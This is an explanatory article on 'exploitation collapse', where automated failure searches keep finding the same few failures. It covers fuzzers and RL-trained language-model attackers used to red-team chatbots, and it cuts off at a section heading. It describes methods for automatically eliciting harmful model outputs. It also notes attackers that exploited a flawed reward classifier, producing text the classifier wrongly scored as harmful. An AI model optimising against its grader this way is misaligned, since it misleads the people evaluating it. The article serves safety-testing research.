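# Exploitation collapse: when an automated search for failures keeps finding the same few

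## What is exploitation collapse in an automated search for failures?

Exploitation collapse happens when an automated search for failures spends nearly all its effort on a few kinds of failure it has already found, while other kinds remain undiscovered. A failure search is any automated procedure that generates inputs to a system, called the target, to find ones that make it misbehave. Software engineers use failure searches to find bugs and security holes in programs. AI developers use them to find text that makes a language model give harmful answers or take harmful actions, a practice they call automated red teaming.

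Most automated searches for failures learn from their own results and try more of whatever has worked. This makes them far more productive than blind guessing, but it also leads them to keep finding the same failures.

Testing programs with random input goes back to the punch-card era. The word "fuzz" dates from 1990, when Miller and colleagues fed random characters to 88 Unix utilities and made between 25% and 33% of them crash or hang, according to *Multi-target Coverage-based Greybox Fuzzing* (Ichikawa, 2025). By March 2025, the OSS-Fuzz project was running such tests continuously on more than 1,000 open-source programs. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) used one language model to write questions for a chatbot and a classifier to flag the offensive replies, and collected tens of thousands of them.

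### One pass of a coverage-guided fuzzer

A fuzzer runs the target over and over on inputs that it generates itself. In the most common design, coverage-guided fuzzing, a little extra code inside the target records which branches of the program each run passes through. The open-source tool AFL made this design popular. AFL++'s *The afl-fuzz approach* describes the loop of its successor, and Wüstholz and Christakis (2018), in *Learning Inputs in Greybox Fuzzing*, give the general version in pseudocode. Some housekeeping aside, one pass goes like this:

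1. The fuzzer picks a seed, which is a saved input (a small valid image file, say, if the target is an image viewer).
2. It assigns the seed an energy, the number of mutated inputs it will make from that seed before moving on. The rule that sets energies is the power schedule.
3. It mutates the seed by flipping bits, overwriting bytes, or deleting and copying blocks.
4. It runs the target on the mutated input and records the branches that the run reached.
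5. If the target crashes, the fuzzer saves the input as a finding. If the target survives but the run reached new code, the input joins the pool of seeds. Otherwise the fuzzer throws it away.

Step 5 lets the fuzzer build on earlier inputs. An input that passes the file header check becomes the starting point for inputs that get further, so the pool gradually reaches deeper into the program. New coverage is only a proxy for finding faults, since a run can execute faulty code without triggering the fault, but it guides the search during the long stretches without a crash.

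The pool is also partly protected against repetition, because an input that only runs code already covered is not added to it. Repetition arises in steps 1 to 3. Schedules typically favour seeds whose mutations have gained coverage before, according to *Fuzzing with Agents?* (2026), and random mutation produces many inputs that follow the same paths whatever the schedule.

### One pass of a trained attacker

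An attacker is a language model that writes inputs meant to make another model, the target, misbehave. A judge, which is a classifier or model that decides whether an attack succeeded, takes the place of a crash detector. The basic procedure of Perez and colleagues had three stages: the attacker writes test questions, the target replies, and a classifier checks the replies. Reinforcement learning adds a fourth stage that adjusts the attacker's policy, which is the probability distribution over the texts it may write.

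Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, sets out a recent version in enough detail to follow. In each pass the attacker writes 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful requests, and the target answers all 1,536. The judge marks each answer 1 for a success or 0 for a failure, and that mark is the whole reward. The training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), then scores each attack against the others in its group of 16:

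advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If 4 of the 16 attacks succeed, the mean is 0.25, each successful attack gets an advantage of about +1.7, and each failed one gets about −0.6. The update uses up to 512 attacks with non-zero advantages, and makes the wording of successful attacks more probable and that of failed ones less probable. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, their advantages are zero and the group contributes nothing to the update. The updated attacker then writes the next 1,536 attacks. In some of Tava's runs, the target also trains after every second pass to refuse attacks that succeeded.

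This reward doesn't depend on what the attacker wrote before. *Stable-GFlowNet* (2026) gives the general objective as maximizing the expected score of an attack drawn from the policy, and an attacker can reach that maximum by writing its single best attack every time. *PIPETTE* (2026), a study of prompt injection (instructions planted in the material that an AI agent reads), likewise criticizes the usual reward for scoring a repeated strategy as highly as a newly discovered one. The attacker's loop therefore lacks even the partial protection that the fuzzer's pool provides.

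### Failures, failure classes and strategies

*Dependability and its Threats*, by Avizienis, Laprie and Randell, defines a failure as the event that occurs when the service a system delivers deviates from correct service. A failure class is a set of failures with one underlying cause, so that a single repair removes them all. Suppose an image viewer reserves too little memory for very wide images. Every file with a large enough width crashes it. There may be billions of such files, but the crashes form one class, and one added check prevents them all.

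Tools can count failures exactly, but they can only estimate the number of distinct classes of failure. AFL++ treats a crash as unique if it involves a change of program state not seen in any earlier crash, so a bug that the fuzzer can reach by several routes counts several times. According to the tool's documentation, this inflates the count, but the inflation should taper off as the run goes on.

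Distinct failures are harder to identify in language models because there is no faulty line of code to point to. Researchers can tell whether two attacks share a cause only by repairing the model against one and then trying the other. Instead, they often sort attacks by strategy, meaning the general approach an attack takes, regardless of its topic or exact wording. Strategies don't always match failure classes, because one repair may stop several strategies, or may stop a strategy only in the wordings the repair covered.

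### Exploration, exploitation and collapse

Any search that learns has to divide a limited number of tries between exploiting, which means trying where past results look best, and exploring, which means trying where it knows little. *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing*, by Manès, Han and colleagues, describes this as a conflict that every fuzzer's scheduling rule faces. The usual mathematical model is the multi-armed bandit, a row of slot machines with unknown payout rates. A sensible gambler samples every machine for a while and then plays mostly the best one.

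That last step is a mistake when the aim is discovery, because the payouts lose their value. Bubeck, Ernst and Garivier (2012) worked out the theory for this case in *Optimal Discovery with Probabilistic Expert Advice*, starting from a problem in running electricity grids. Operators may have only minutes to learn which of more than 100,000 possible disturbances would endanger the system, too little time to simulate them all. A quick method for suggesting dangerous disturbances tends to suggest the same few, and after some draws it may find new ones no faster than picking at random.

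In this model, a dangerous item counts only the first time it is found. If the sources of suggestions don't overlap, the best rule is to query the source most likely to yield a new item at each step, so a rich source loses priority as its unseen items run out. The search can partly recover from a poor choice, because the items it missed are still there to find if it goes back for them. An attacker rewarded for every success, including repeats, has no reason to go back, because its training treats discovery as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which repeating a successful choice keeps earning reward.

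Papers on trained attackers call the result mode collapse or diversity reduction. In Tava's *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), attacks lost over a third of their initial spread while their success rate rose.

The second half of the definition, that other kinds of failure remain unfound, distinguishes collapse from exhaustion. An exhausted search has found every kind of failure, so it has done its job even if it keeps producing repeats. Both can produce logs with many hits and nothing new, and telling them apart may require a different search.

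Wüstholz and Christakis wrote a small function with five possible paths and ran the fuzzer AFL on it for 12 hours. AFL generated about 311 million inputs and reached four of the paths. Their own method, which uses earlier runs to estimate how far an input is from flipping a branch, reached all five in 0.27 seconds with 372 inputs. The path AFL missed required one 32-bit number to equal exactly 42, which random mutation produces about once in four billion attempts. AFL stalled before exhausting the program because of this narrow condition, whereas a search in collapse stalls because it is rewarded for repeats.

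### Ten classes and a thousand tries

Suppose a target has ten failure classes, and a tester has 1,000 tries and can aim each one at a chosen class. Tries aimed at the one easy class succeed half the time, while tries aimed at any of the nine hard classes succeed only 1% of the time. A class counts as found once a try aimed at it succeeds. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, then *n* tries find the class with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

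An even split of the budget gives each class 100 tries. The easy class yields 50 hits on average and is almost certain to be found. Each hard class yields one hit on average, and the chance of finding it is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The expected total is 59 hits and 1 + 9 × 0.634 ≈ 6.7 classes.

If 910 tries instead go to the easy class and 10 to each of the others, the easy class gives 455 hits and the hard ones give 0.9 in total. The chance of finding any given hard class drops to 9.6%. The total is about 456 hits and 1.9 classes found. The attack success rate, here the share of tries that succeed, has risen from 5.9% to 45.6%, but most of the coverage has been lost.

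The rule of Bubeck and colleagues suggests a third plan, which is to leave each class after its first hit and move on.

| Allocation of tries | Expected hits | Success rate | Expected classes found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 910 on the easy class, 10 on each hard one | 456 | 45.6% | 1.9 |
| 100 on each class | 59 | 5.9% | 6.7 |
| Leave each class after its first hit | 9 | about 1% | 9.2 |

The success rate ranks the three plans in exactly the wrong order for anyone who wants to know what is broken.

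Even under the equal split, 50 of the 59 hits (85%) come from the easy class, which received a tenth of the tries. A list of findings dominated by one kind of failure is therefore weak evidence of collapse, and how the tries were divided among the classes is better evidence.

The size of the loss depends on how rare the hard classes are. If their hit rate were 10% instead of 1%, ten tries at each would find about two thirds of them, and the lopsided plan would still find 6.9 classes. Real searches are also harder than this one because the number of classes is unknown, it is often impossible to tell which class a hit belongs to, and tries cannot be aimed at a class as precisely.

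### Repair, certification and the case for a narrow search

Someone repairing the target would get only about two repairs out of the 456 hits in the example. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a working loop of finding and repairing failures in a browser agent, a model that clicks and types on web pages for its user. When OpenAI's trained attacker finds a new class of successful attack, OpenAI retrains the agent against that class and improves the safeguards around it. Once the attacker stops finding new classes, the loop can only improve existing repairs.

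If the target is repaired by training it on the attacks the search finds, a narrow search exposes it to only a few kinds of attack. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker and a target together and found that the attacks lost their variety. They suggest that this may have limited the target's resistance to unfamiliar attacks, which is plausible but not established.

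A certifier has to draw conclusions from searches that find no failures. Security auditors already use fuzzing to offer users some assurance about software, as Manès and colleagues note. Suppose the developer in the example repairs the easy class, and an auditor reruns the lopsided search without changing its allocation. The 910 tries at the repaired class now find nothing, and the chance that the other 90 also find nothing is 0.99⁹⁰, or about 40%. In that case, the auditor reports zero failures in 1,000 tries on a system that still has nine open failure classes. With 100 tries at each class, the chance of that report is roughly 1 in 8,500. Perez and colleagues note that a run without failures indicates low risk only on the distribution of cases that the search tried.

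A narrow search can still be the right one when a developer already knows of a flaw and wants to measure how often it occurs and how bad it gets, because the repeated failures provide the data. In the example, the estimated hit rate of the easy class has a standard error of 1.7 percentage points after 910 tries, against 5 points after 100. Once a few questions had drawn harmful replies, Perez and colleagues trained the attacker to draw more, partly to have enough for large-scale analysis.

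Fuzzing has its own version of this. According to AFL's user guide, the seriousness of some crashes is hard to judge without a lot of debugging. The tool has a crash exploration mode that starts from a crashing input and looks for other routes through the program that still end in a crash.

Attacking one weakness repeatedly is also a reasonable way to test whether a repair holds, and OpenAI describes feeding techniques seen in real attacks back into its loop for much the same reason. Because a real adversary needs only one attack that works, the success rate of the best known attack is more useful than a count of classes for estimating how easily a determined adversary could get in.

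## How narrow do attackers become when only success is rewarded?

Perez and colleagues measured this narrowing in 2022. Their target was a chatbot built on Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters. Gopher also wrote the opening questions, and a smaller version of it judged the replies. They compared four ways of producing the questions:

- Zero-shot generation: the attacker continues a list of questions to ask someone, with no examples to copy.
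- Few-shot generation: the prompt also holds five earlier questions, mostly ones that drew offensive replies.
- Supervised learning: the attacker trains for one pass on the zero-shot questions that worked.
- Reinforcement learning: the attacker starts from the supervised version and earns a reward of −log(1 − *p*) per question, where *p* is the classifier's probability that the reply was offensive.

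To keep the attacker from settling on a single high-scoring question, Perez and colleagues added a KL penalty, a training cost that grows as the policy moves away from a reference model. Their reference was the supervised attacker. Training minimized a weighted sum:

loss = α × KL penalty + (1 − α) × reinforcement-learning loss

They tried α at 0.4, 0.35 and 0.3. The smaller α is, the further the attacker can drift in pursuit of reward.

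They measured variety with Self-BLEU, which compares each question with 1,000 others from the same method and scores its word overlap with the closest match. A score of 100 would mean a verbatim copy. They also measured the share of three-word sequences that were unique. For comparison, they included questions that paid human adversaries had written for an earlier dataset.

| Source of questions | Offensive replies | Self-BLEU (higher = more alike) | Unique three-word sequences |
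|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 3.7% | 42.3 | 70.5% |
| Few-shot | 7.7% | 44.3 | 66.8% |
| Supervised | 8.7% | 49.8 | 61.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.4 | 13.9% | 51.8 | 60.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.35 | 27.7% | 79.3 | 33.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.3 | 42.3% | 84.4 | 23.3% |
| Human adversaries | 11.7% | 48.5 | 69.1% |

With the weakest penalty, 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible". The attacker kept asking the chatbot what it would do if it were invisible, because that question often drew an offensive answer.

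Perez and colleagues plotted success against variety and described the result as a trade-off, but the variety lost for a given gain in success differed greatly between settings. Moving from zero-shot questions to reinforcement learning at α = 0.4 nearly quadrupled the success rate and lowered the share of unique sequences by ten percentage points. Moving from 0.4 to 0.35 doubled the success rate again but cut the unique share almost in half. At α = 0.4, the attacker roughly matched the human adversaries on both measures. A developer watching only the success rate would have seen steady improvement across all three settings and missed the sharp drop in variety between 0.4 and 0.35.

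Zero-shot sampling had already found the invisibility question. Its 500,000 questions produced 18,444 offensive replies, and Perez and colleagues grouped the questions behind those replies by content. One group asked what the chatbot would do without rules or consequences, and included a question about becoming invisible. Other groups asked about embarrassing moments or favourite things, and drew vulgar replies. The attacker trained with reinforcement learning devoted most of its questions to the invisibility pattern, which is close to the definition of exploitation collapse. Nobody retrained the chatbot against the invisibility questions to see whether the embarrassing-moment questions still drew vulgar replies, so it's unclear whether the groups are separate failure classes.

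A small follow-up, *No Offense Taken* (2023), used GPT-2 Large as the attacker and got a less uniform result. The attacker narrowed only when reinforcement learning made it much more successful, though this is a single comparison. With an attacker first fine-tuned on few-shot questions, reinforcement learning raised the rate of offensive replies from 42% to 69%, and Self-BLEU rose from 51 to 59, meaning the questions became more alike. With an attacker first fine-tuned on zero-shot questions, the rate barely changed (3.7% to 4.2%) and Self-BLEU fell from 45 to 39.

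### Taking the diversity term away

Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Explore, Establish, Exploit*, rewarded their attacker directly for variety, then tested what happened without that reward. The attacker was GPT-2-large. Its full reward combined a classifier's confidence that the target's output was harmful with the average distance between the embeddings of the prompts in a batch. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, so that texts with similar content lie close together.

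Casper and colleagues ran the comparison in two experiments. In the first, the attacker tried to get toxic text out of GPT-2-xl (1.5 billion parameters). With the full reward, 31% of the target's outputs were toxic on average, compared with less than 1% without an attacker. When they removed the diversity term, the attacker wrote prompts made almost entirely of the words "would" and "you", and none of the outputs were toxic. In the second experiment, the attacker tried to make GPT-3 (text-davinci-002) state falsehoods. With the full reward, the classifiers flagged 74% of outputs as false. Without the diversity term, 61 of 100 sampled prompts were identical.

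The second result seems to be a more extreme version of the 2022 finding. The first is odder, because an attacker that repeats itself and never succeeds isn't exploiting any failure of the target. Training may have broken down, or the attacker may have found text that its reward classifier wrongly scored as toxic. Casper and colleagues saw something similar to the latter elsewhere in the same work. When they trained the classifier on an existing set of true and false claims, it flagged 95% of the outputs as false, but the outputs were mostly violent or abusive text that made no checkable claim.

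So the ablation is good evidence that this attacker needed the diversity term to train properly, but weaker evidence about how far a working attacker narrows when only success is rewarded. Other attackers don't always need a diversity term. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) compared Qwen3-8B attackers trained with and without a similar term and judged it beneficial overall. But when the term was added to what had been the best configuration, training collapsed and success rates became extremely low, which the paper could not explain.

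### Three runs in November 2026

Tava tried to reproduce the loss of variety that Bullwinkel and colleagues had reported, using a longer measurement and a definition of narrowing fixed before training began.

Each of the three runs had 12 rounds. In each round, the attacker (Qwen2.5-14B) made two of the GRPO passes described earlier, and then the target (Phi-4-mini) trained once, for a total of 24 attacker updates and 12 target updates per run. The attacker's reward depended only on success, and its loss included a very light KL penalty.

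After each of its updates, the attacker wrote eight attacks for each of 26 harmful requests that Tava had kept out of training. Tava scored these attacks against the original, untrained target, because a target that was learning to refuse could have hidden the attacker's progress.

The measure of variety is attack diversity retention (ADR), which compares the attacker's spread with its own spread before training. Write *d*(*b*, *u*) for the average cosine distance between two valid attacks on request *b* after *u* updates, taken over every possible pair. Cosine distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, so it is zero when they point the same way. Eight attacks make 28 pairs. Then

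ADR(*u*) = Σ *d*(*b*, *u*) / Σ *d*(*b*, 0)

where both sums run over the requests and 0 marks the untrained attacker. A value of 1 means that the attacks on a typical request are as spread out as they were at the start. In the second run, the mean distance went from 0.228 to 0.137 by the last update, which gives an ADR of 0.60.

The formula compares only attacks on the same request. An attacker that learned eight very different templates and reused them for every request could therefore keep an ADR near 1.

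Tava set the threshold at 0.75, a loss of a quarter of the original spread. A run counted as narrowed only if the whole 95% interval around its ADR was below this threshold. Its attacks also had to remain valid and have a first-attempt success rate at least ten percentage points above the untrained attacker's, which rules out an attacker that has simply broken. The target had to have trained at least twice without starting to refuse many harmless prompts. Tava checked every four rounds on an additional set of attacks.

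| Check | ADR in runs 1, 2, 3 | Requests where the first attack succeeded, runs 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1, 1, 1 | 4%, 0%, 0% |
| Round 4 | 1.08, 0.84, 0.79 | 42%, 4%, 35% |
| Round 8 | 0.67, 0.77, 0.79 | 92%, 38%, 58% |
| Round 12 | 0.63, 0.61, 0.63 | 85%, 58%, 77% |

All three runs first met the criterion at round 12. The first run had narrowly missed it at round 8, when its ADR was 0.67 but the interval reached 0.754.

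Two of the runs became more varied before they narrowed. The first reached an ADR of 1.41 after one update and stayed above 1 for eight updates. The second reached 1.66 after two updates. The third started at about 1 and then fell. Here too, success rose early without any loss of variety. At round 4, the first run's attacker already succeeded on 42% of requests at the first attempt, and anyone who stopped there would have reported that both its success and its variety were improving.

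Before training, at least one of the eight attacks succeeded on between 15% and 23% of the 26 requests. By the end, at least one succeeded on every request in all three runs. Variety fell as success rose over the 24 updates, with rank correlations between −0.84 and −0.91. But ADR correlated about as strongly with the update number, and anything that rises during training would show much the same relationship, so we can't tell from these correlations whether success drives the narrowing.

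### What the attackers lost

Tava counted two attacks as near-duplicates if the cosine similarity of their embeddings was above 0.95. The near-duplicate share rose from at most 4.5% to between 13% and 21%, so most attacks were still outside that cutoff, even at an ADR of 0.63. This is much less repetition than 61 identical prompts in 100.

It also doesn't translate directly into a loss of strategies. Tava automatically sorted the successful training attacks into seven broad strategies. With the runs pooled, one strategy's share of successes grew from 14% in the first three updates to 63% in the last three. But the final mix of strategies differed greatly between runs. At the last update, that strategy accounted for 79% of successes in the first run but 32% in the third, where three others accounted for 30%, 19% and 17%. Yet both runs had an ADR of 0.63 at the final check.

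*CoFiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) helps explain why the two can differ. It compared attacks that shared a request, a strategy or both. With one embedding model and one list of strategies, two attacks on the same request had a mean similarity of 0.72 if they used the same strategy and 0.65 if they used different ones. For attacks with the same strategy but different requests, the mean was 0.35. Embeddings mostly reflect what an attack requests and are much less sensitive to its strategy.

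By those figures, if an attacker starts with a different strategy for every attack on a request and ends with one strategy for all of them, the mean distance falls roughly from 0.35 to 0.28, a ratio of 0.81. Song and colleagues' other three combinations of embedding model and strategy list give ratios between 0.71 and 0.78. A complete loss of strategic variety might therefore leave ADR only just below Tava's threshold, or above it. Song and colleagues used different embedding models and prompts from Tava's, so the numbers don't carry over exactly. Still, a fall to about 0.6 probably means that attacks within a strategy also became more alike, which would fit the third run.

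Attack length also accounts for part of the narrowing. Longer attacks tend to lie closer together in embedding space, even when the attacker is untrained, and training raised the average length from 217, 222 and 209 characters to 410, 258 and 431. When Tava repeated the comparison within bands of similar length, the final values rose to 0.71, 0.68 and 0.72, and every interval extended past 0.75 but stayed below 1. After this adjustment, the attackers have still lost about 30% of their spread, but no run clearly passes the test that Tava had set. The adjustment is imperfect because in two runs nearly all the late attacks fell into the longest band, which has no upper limit.

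Word-based measures give different results again. In a second study, on the causes of narrowing, Tava found almost no change in the overlap of three-word sequences between attacks on the same request. The attacks shared very few sequences to begin with, so the measure had little room to change. Perez and colleagues saw their attacker's collapse plainly in its repeated words, whereas the 2026 attackers kept varying their words while their embeddings became more similar. Nobody has compared the old and new attackers with the same measure.

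### How far the result carries

Tava decided when to stop after looking at the results. Budget was one consideration, but the decision came after update 22, when all three runs had intervals entirely below 0.75. Stopping at such a moment favours a positive finding, because ADR varies a lot between updates. The first run was at 0.66 after update 16 and back at 0.83 after update 18. In each run, the whole interval was below the threshold at only three or four of the 24 updates.

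Tava drew the final attacks after making the decision, but they were not a fresh sample. They came from the same attackers on the same 26 requests, and between 47% and 74% of the texts were identical to ones from the checkpoint just before. The training attacks are better evidence of narrowing because they cover 96 other requests. Their spread over the last three batches was 66% to 69% of their spread in the first. It seems safe to say that these attackers narrowed by about a third. It is unknown whether they would have stayed below 0.75 or kept falling.

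The 26 requests were also a development set, which researchers use to make decisions during a project. Tava reserved 208 more requests from the same collection and 172 from another as test sets, but never scored them. The intervals around each ADR account for the choice of requests but not for variation between training runs. The three final values are close together, which is reassuring, but three runs on one shared set of requests are a small sample.

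A single classifier labelled attacks as successes or failures, and no person checked the labels. If it overcounts successes for one style of attack, the attacker will drift towards that style whether or not the target is weak there. Casper and colleagues' attackers exploited a classifier in this way. If that happened here, the narrowing would reflect a flaw in the classifier rather than a weakness in the target.

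Tava used one attacker and one target, both fairly small models with public weights, and each attack was a single message. Gopher was much larger but predates 2022. These experiments don't show how quickly a current frontier model would narrow if trained as an attacker. It might find many more ways to succeed and so repeat itself less, or it might find the best one sooner and so narrow faster.

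## Why does rewarding success narrow the attacks?

An attacker rewarded only for success does best by concentrating on its most successful strategy, so even perfect training would narrow its attacks. Common update rules also narrow them by reinforcing whatever the attacker already writes most often, even when a rarer alternative works just as well.

### The best policy for a success reward

Let *r*(*x*) be the expected reward of an attack *x*. If only success earns reward, *r*(*x*) is the chance that the attack succeeds. Training usually also subtracts a KL penalty with weight β, so the best policy π is the one that maximizes

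J(π) = average of *r*(*x*) under π − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π_ref is the reference model, usually the attacker before this training. KL(π ‖ π_ref) is the average of log(π(*x*)/π_ref(*x*)) over attacks drawn from π.

To find the maximum, multiply each π_ref(*x*) by exp(*r*(*x*)/β), then divide by the total, Z, so that the results add up to 1:

π\*(*x*) = π_ref(*x*) · exp(*r*(*x*)/β) / Z

Solving this for *r*(*x*) and substituting the result into J leaves

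J(π) = β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π\*)

The first term is the same for every policy, and the KL term is zero only when π equals π\*, so the best policy is π\*.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, use this standard result to work out how varied the best policy is. They compare two options by their log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities. Z cancels, which leaves

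log(π\*(1)/π\*(2)) = log(π_ref(1)/π_ref(2)) + (*r*(1) − *r*(2))/β

Suppose the reference model uses two strategies equally often, so the first term is zero, and one succeeds 60% of the time and the other 50%. With β = 0.05, the second term is 2, so the best policy uses the stronger strategy e², or about 7.4, times as often as the weaker one. With β = 0.01, the ratio is e¹⁰, or about 22,000. With β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a common setting, it is about 10⁴³.

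Now suppose that the strategies are equally successful, but the reference model uses one for 10% of its attacks and the other for 0.1%. The reward term vanishes, so the odds stay at 100 to 1 for every value of β. If all other attacks fail, weakening the penalty increases both strategies' shares by the same factor, until they make up about 99% and 1% of attacks.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes from the same formula that the best policy can't collapse onto a single option, because it gives a nonzero probability to everything the reference model might write. That is true, but the probability can still be too small to matter. At odds of 22,000 to 1, an attacker that writes 1,536 attacks per pass would try the weaker strategy about once every 14 passes.

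The extreme odds depend on the assumption that all attacks within a strategy are equally likely to work. Suppose instead that each exact text either always works or never does, as it would against a target that always answers the same text in the same way. With a weak penalty, the best policy then keeps every working text from both strategies in its original proportion, so the strategies end at 60 to 50, or 1.2 to 1. Real attackers probably fall between these two cases. They can learn which texts work, but an update that makes one successful text more likely also makes similar texts more likely, including some that fail.

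The direction of the KL penalty also affects how much the search narrows. GX-Chen and colleagues note that common implementations of GRPO may in effect penalize KL(π_ref ‖ π) instead. The best policy is then β · π_ref(*x*)/(Λ − *r*(*x*)), where Λ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the 60% and 50% example, the odds are far milder, at 4.2 to 1 for β = 0.05 and 20 to 1 for β = 0.01. Equally successful strategies still keep their original odds.

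### Two rules for how the odds move

The best policy describes where training would end if it ran to completion. For the route there, the simplest model is an idealized update that multiplies each probability by a factor depending on the option's advantage, meaning its reward minus the current average. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, write it as

new *p*(*x*) ∝ *p*(*x*) · exp(η · *A*(*x*))

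where η is the step size and *A*(*x*) the advantage. The average cancels when two options are compared, so each update shifts their log-odds by η(*r*(1) − *r*(2)). With η = 1, strategies that succeed 60% and 50% of the time move from even odds to 7.4 to 1 after 20 updates, and to 22,000 to 1 after 100. These are the same odds as before because *t* updates without a penalty lead to the policy that is best for β = 1/(η*t*). Training for longer therefore has the same effect as weakening the penalty. Equally successful strategies keep their odds.

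Plain gradient training behaves differently. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, give each outcome its own adjustable score, or logit, and turn the logits into probabilities with the softmax function, *p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ)/Σ exp(*z*ₖ). The gradient of the average reward with respect to *z*ᵢ is *p*ᵢ*a*ᵢ, where *a*ᵢ is the advantage of outcome *i*. It follows that

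rate of change of log(*p*ᵢ/*p*ⱼ) = *p*ᵢ*a*ᵢ − *p*ⱼ*a*ⱼ

The extra factor *p*ᵢ appears because the policy gets feedback about an outcome only when it samples that outcome, so common outcomes receive more updates. If two outcomes are equally good, with advantage *a*, the log-odds between them change at the rate *a*(*p*ᵢ − *p*ⱼ). The more common outcome's lead therefore grows, and it grows faster as it gets larger.

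For example, suppose that two strategies always succeed and make up 20% and 10% of attacks, while the other 70% always fail and share a single logit. Solving the equations gives this path:

| Overall success rate | First strategy | Second strategy | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 20% | 10% | 2 to 1 |
| 77% | 60% | 17% | 3.5 to 1 |
| 93% | 80% | 13% | 6 to 1 |
| 98% | 90% | 8% | 11 to 1 |

The second strategy gains at first, while both are replacing failures, then declines even though it never fails. Under the idealized update, the odds would have stayed at 2 to 1.

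Training can even favor a common strategy over a better but rarer one for a while. Suppose a strategy that succeeds 60% of the time makes up 1% of attacks, one that succeeds 50% of the time makes up 10%, and everything else fails. The weaker strategy's logit initially rises about eight times as fast as the stronger one's. In an exact calculation, the stronger strategy would eventually overtake the weaker one, whose advantage over the average shrinks to zero as the average approaches 50%. In practice, the stronger strategy overtakes only if the attacker is still trying it by then.

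Sinha and colleagues demonstrated the frequency effect on a grid with two equally rewarded destinations, one reachable by 35 routes and the other by 7. An agent trained using GRPO with an entropy bonus reached both early in training, but later went to the one with 35 routes on nearly every attempt. By analogy, an attacker may favour a strategy because there are more ways to word it.

### Which rule fits language models?

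Researchers have reached different conclusions about GRPO depending on which rule they used. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (*The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*, 2026) start from the idealized rule and conclude that equally good solutions keep their odds on average. Rad and colleagues use the softmax gradient and conclude that the option with an early lead takes over, as do Lochab, Li and Zhang (*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, 2026). Neither rule describes a language model exactly, because a language model has no separate logit for each strategy.

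Measurements during training support the softmax version. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) ranked correct solutions by the probability the model gave them, and found that GRPO was less likely to reinforce the improbable ones. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to answer either "1" or "2", with full reward for both. The best policy would have kept the original odds between the two answers, but all but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty ended up giving a single answer, usually "1", which the untrained model already preferred.

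The equation from Sinha and colleagues is a good approximation only when any KL penalty in the objective is light, as is common in attacker training. Such a penalty pulls the odds back towards those of the reference model, so the paper overstates the result when it presents the equation as holding regardless of the penalty.

Turner and Einhorn, in *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, blame the related fact that these methods let one kind of rewarded event produce unlimited further updates. One commenter replied that poor exploration is more to blame, meaning that training commits to an option before trying enough others. The grid experiment suggests that poor exploration isn't the whole explanation, since GRPO stopped visiting a destination it had already found. Exploration still matters for strategies the attacker has never tried, because neither rule can raise a probability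 of zero.

### GRPO's advantages and the role of chance

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO. Many earlier methods train a second network, called a critic, to predict an output's reward. GRPO drops the critic, which is typically as large as the policy, and uses the average reward of a group of outputs instead (*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, 2024).

When rewards are only 0 or 1, the advantages depend on a single number, the share *m* of the group that succeeds. Each success gets √((1 − *m*)/*m*) and each failure gets −√(*m*/(1 − *m*)). For a group of 16 attacks:

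| Successes out of 16 | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3.9 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.7 | −0.58 |
| 8 | +1 | −1 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.9 |
| 0 or 16 | no update | no update |

A successful attack gets a large advantage when few others in its group succeed, but nothing extra for using a rare strategy. If all 16 attacks in a group succeed, 15 with one strategy and the other with a new one, the group has no effect on training.

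This weighting makes early training depend heavily on isolated successes. In the three runs of Tava's first study, groups with a single success supplied 45% to 66% of all positive advantage over the first three updates, but only 2% to 8% over the last three.

Chance also plays a role because the groups are small. If an attacker uses two equally successful strategies equally often, a group of 16 attacks splits exactly 8 to 8 only about 20% of the time. In the other groups, one strategy gets more reinforcement by luck. Rad and colleagues compare this to genetic drift, in which a gene variant spreads through a small population without being any better. The typical size of these fluctuations is inversely proportional to the square root of the group size.

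Drift can narrow an attacker's range of attacks even under the idealized rule. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar show that the odds between equally good solutions wander at random until only a few solutions are left. Under the softmax rule, a solution that gets ahead by chance also gains further because of that lead. In simulations by Lochab and colleagues, GRPO started from a policy that used each correct answer equally often and still collapsed onto an arbitrary one. This may also be why a few of GX-Chen and colleagues' runs settled on the less likely answer.

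Rare strategies are also seldom sampled. A strategy that makes up 0.1% of attacks has only a 1.6% chance of appearing in a group of 16. When it doesn't appear, it gets no reinforcement, and it loses share as other successful attacks become more likely. Lochab and colleagues conclude that a strategy this rare effectively cannot recover.

That conclusion fits a model trained on a single prompt better than an attacker trained on many requests. Tava's attacker wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 requests, so a strategy used in 0.1% of attacks had a 79% chance of appearing at least once in each pass, and success on one request could make that strategy more likely on the others. The leading strategy can also spread to all the requests in this way.

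### Six candidate causes

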